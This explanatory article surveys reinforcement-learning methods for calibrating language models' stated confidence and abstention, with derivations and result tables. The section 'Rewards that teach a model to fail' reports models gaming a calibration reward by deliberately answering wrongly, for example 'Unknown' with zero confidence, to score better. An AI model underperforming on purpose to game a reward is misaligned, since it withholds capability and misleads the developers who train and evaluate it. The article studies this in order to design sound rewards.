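Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns t and an error earns 0. The model writes an answer with a stated confidence p, and a program submits the answer if p is at least t and abstains otherwise. Let v be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The reward is v for every t up to p, and t for every t above p. Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives

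R = ∫₀ᵖ v dt + ∫ₚ¹ t dt = pv + (1 − p²)/2

If a model reports confidence p in an answer whose true probability of being correct is q, its expected reward is pq + (1 − p²)/2. The slope with respect to p is q − p, so the expected reward is highest when p = q. That maximum is (1 + q²)/2, which rises with q, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

A wrong answer earns 0.05 with a stated confidence of 0.95, and 0.5 with a stated confidence of 0. Because v² = v, the formula can also be written as

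R = ½[1 + v − (p − v)²]

Apart from the constants, which do not affect the best strategy, this is one point for a correct answer minus the squared error used in the Brier score.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the reward v − (p − v)², a method they called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its uncertainty and then states a confidence. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA. To make some much harder than others, the researchers removed none, one or both of the passages needed for the answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six datasets it had not trained on.

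| Model | Right, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Right, new datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded only for correct answers | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. It also improved discrimination, which recalibrating the stated scores could not have done. But on HotpotQA, the average token probability of answers from the model rewarded only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. Recalibrating those probabilities might have worked about as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, though their AUROC on the new datasets was only 0.60.

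Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. When the model rewarded only for correctness was asked to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

### Rewards that teach a model to fail

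A model rewarded only for calibration can get a perfect Brier score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on a modified HotpotQA after training with each of five rewards.

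| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The strength of the penalty matters because an answer with honestly stated confidence loses points whenever its outcome is uncertain. If the penalty is twice the squared error, an honest answer with probability q of being correct earns q(2q − 1) on average. This is negative when q is below 0.5, so the model scores better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. With the logarithmic penalty, deliberate failure scores better for any q below about 0.65. As expected, accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions, and some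 of the trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Tan and colleagues derive two conditions on the reward that rule out this strategy. The model's expected reward must be highest when it reports its true probability, and its expected reward under honest reporting must rise with that probability. A reward equal to correctness minus the squared error meets both conditions. But meeting them does not guarantee good training. On a set of mathematics problems, another reward that met both conditions reduced accuracy on easy questions from 53 to 33 percent.

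Rewards that meet the conditions can still penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. Some penalise a confidence score that is 0.2 too high more than one that is 0.2 too low, and models trained with them tended to be less overconfident. Such rewards could be useful if overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence.

### Training a model to follow a threshold

The rewards above produce a confidence score, and separate software must decide whether to act on it. A developer might prefer to state the required reliability in the prompt and have the model abstain when it would fall short. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with a different threshold in each prompt and a matching penalty for errors, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold.

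*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the training algorithm, which samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are right. A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. After the division, right answers get a value of 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58 at both thresholds, so the model can't learn from the size of the penalty. Without the division, the values are 1.5 and −0.5 at the lower threshold, and 7.5 and −2.5 at the higher one.

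Removing the division lets the penalty grow without limit as the threshold approaches 1, which can destabilise training. He et al. therefore multiply all rewards at a threshold t by (1 − t)ᵇ and raise b gradually from 0 to 1. The multiplier is positive and the same for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so it doesn't affect whether answering is worthwhile.

After this training, Qwen3-4B did respond to the threshold in the prompt. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68 to 81 percent. It also responded to small changes in the threshold, whereas the RLCR model tested alongside it reported confidence only in steps of 0.1. At the 0.9 threshold, average accuracy still fell short of the requested 90 percent, and the shortfall was much larger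 on some subjects.

On SimpleQA Verified, the model answered 5 percent of questions correctly when it had to answer all of them. If abstaining had not improved its accuracy at all, it would have missed the thresholds from 0 to 0.9 by an average of 0.41, and it actually missed them by 0.38. After training on mathematics and HotpotQA, the model could barely tell which questions about obscure facts it could answer correctly.

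### Training models that use retrieved documents

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer or abstain after reading five Wikipedia passages. The confidence score c is the average token probability rather than a number the model states. The reward is 1 − ½(1 − c)² for a right answer and −1 − ½c² for a wrong one, so the penalty for a wrong answer grows with the model's confidence.

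The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. If one of six sampled answers is right, the model's true accuracy on the question has a 94 percent chance of being below one half, assuming all accuracies were equally likely beforehand. The reward for abstaining is then 0.44. If five of the six are right, the reward is −0.44.

The training reduced ECE by 30.8 percent on average for two models on three datasets. Even so, ECE on HotpotQA was still about 0.34 for both models. The accuracy of the answers also rose compared with TruthRL, an earlier method that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, it rose from 63 to 69 percent. The published scores imply these results per 100 questions:

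| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 34 | 19 | 47 |
| CalibraRL | 27 | 12 | 61 |

CalibraRL avoided seven errors but also lost seven right answers, so the difference between right and wrong answers hardly changed. A stricter threshold could have had a similar effect. The improvement was clearer for Qwen2.5-7B, for which this difference rose from 15 to 21 per 100 questions, averaged over the three datasets.

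### Whether the gains hold on new subjects

RLCR's average ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on datasets not used in training. This was still less than half the error of the model rewarded only for correctness, but Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error is often high in absolute terms. The model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

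Wu and colleagues tested a larger change of subject between training and testing. After their attempt with thresholds in the prompt failed, they trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a reward equivalent to RLCR's, then tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems and on SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts. The table gives smooth ECE, the version without fixed bins.

| Test | Model | Right | Smooth ECE | AUROC |
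|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Before training | 29% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | After training | 40% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| SimpleQA | Before training | 6% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| SimpleQA | After training | 6% | 0.46 | 0.70 |

The paper concludes that calibration is a transferable skill, independent of factual knowledge, and notes that the trained model's calibration error on SimpleQA was similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. That similarity is not very impressive, because Gemini was also very badly calibrated, with an error of 0.45. If the trained model was overconfident at every level, its average reported confidence was about 52 percent, while only 6 percent of its answers were right.

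A model's ranking of answers by confidence may transfer to new subjects better than its confidence scores do. RLCR's AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the new datasets, although its ECE rose sevenfold. In such a case, a developer could correct the scores with a modest number of graded answers from the new subject. But the evidence is mixed. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on mathematics instead, its AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60 on new subjects, and the AUROC of Wu's model fell from 0.90 to 0.70.

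All these experiments used open models with at most 30 billion parameters. The results do not show how much calibration training would help the largest commercial models, or whether their developers already use it.

### How many correct answers a low error rate costs

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* argues that better calibration will not solve the main problem, because models may be unable to separate their errors from their correct answers. It reports that AUROC, which measures this separation, is usually between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. In a simulation of a well-calibrated model with a 25 percent error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the error rate to 5 percent required discarding 52 percent of the correct answers.

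The loss appears to be even greater than this suggests, because the paper's figures fit an error rate measured over all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 1,000 questions, the simulated model would keep 360 of its 750 correct answers and 50 of its 250 errors, so 12 percent of the answers it gave would still be wrong. The last column below shows the loss if only 5 percent of the given answers may be wrong, assuming that the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow normal curves of equal width.

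| AUROC | Correct answers lost, errors at 5% of all questions | Correct answers lost, errors at 5% of given answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 94% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 46% |
| 0.95 | under 5% | 11% |

The training experiments partly answer this objection. Wu and colleagues raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.90 on mathematics, which shows that an untrained model's discrimination is not a fixed limit. But a model can check a calculation by redoing it, which doesn't work for an obscure fact it never learned. On SimpleQA, their trained model reached only 0.70. GPT-5, the best model in their comparison, reached 0.84, still within the paper's range. For factual questions without outside sources, the results so far therefore support the objection, but they don't prove a permanent limit.

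The paper recommends plotting the number of correct answers kept at each error rate, since a model can reduce its errors just by abstaining more. A new method is an improvement only if it keeps more correct answers at the same error rate.

### Expressing doubt instead of abstaining

The same paper proposes that models answer questions they are unsure about and say how unsure they are. If a well-calibrated model is 60 percent confident in each of 100 answers, abstaining on all of them avoids 40 errors but loses 60 correct answers. Giving them as tentative suggestions keeps all 60. The paper calls this faithful uncertainty, meaning that the wording matches how likely the model is to give the same answer again. A model that hedged every answer equally would not meet this standard.

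Faithful uncertainty, in which a model's stated confidence matches its own tendency to give an answer, should be easier to achieve than perfect discrimination between correct and incorrect answers, because it doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. It is still hard to teach. If developers fine-tune a model on a fixed set of answers and "I don't know" responses, some examples will express doubt about facts the model knows, and others will express confidence about facts it doesn't. The right response to a question also changes as the model learns.

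The paper's proposal works partly by redefining hallucinations as errors stated with confidence, so a false claim no longer counts as one once it is hedged. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, hedged wording made people's confidence more accurate but did not improve their choice of answers. A tentative answer is most useful when the reader can check it, because checking a suggested date, for example, is often easier than finding one from scratch.

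A hedge is less useful to software that must accept or reject a claim, unless the hedge triggers another step. The paper suggests that AI agents should use their uncertainty to decide when to search for information, which would avoid needless searches and catch some errors. But a model that had learned the misprinted date of 1874 from many copied texts would give the same answer every time, so it could state the date without a hedge, skip the search and still meet the definition of faithful uncertainty.
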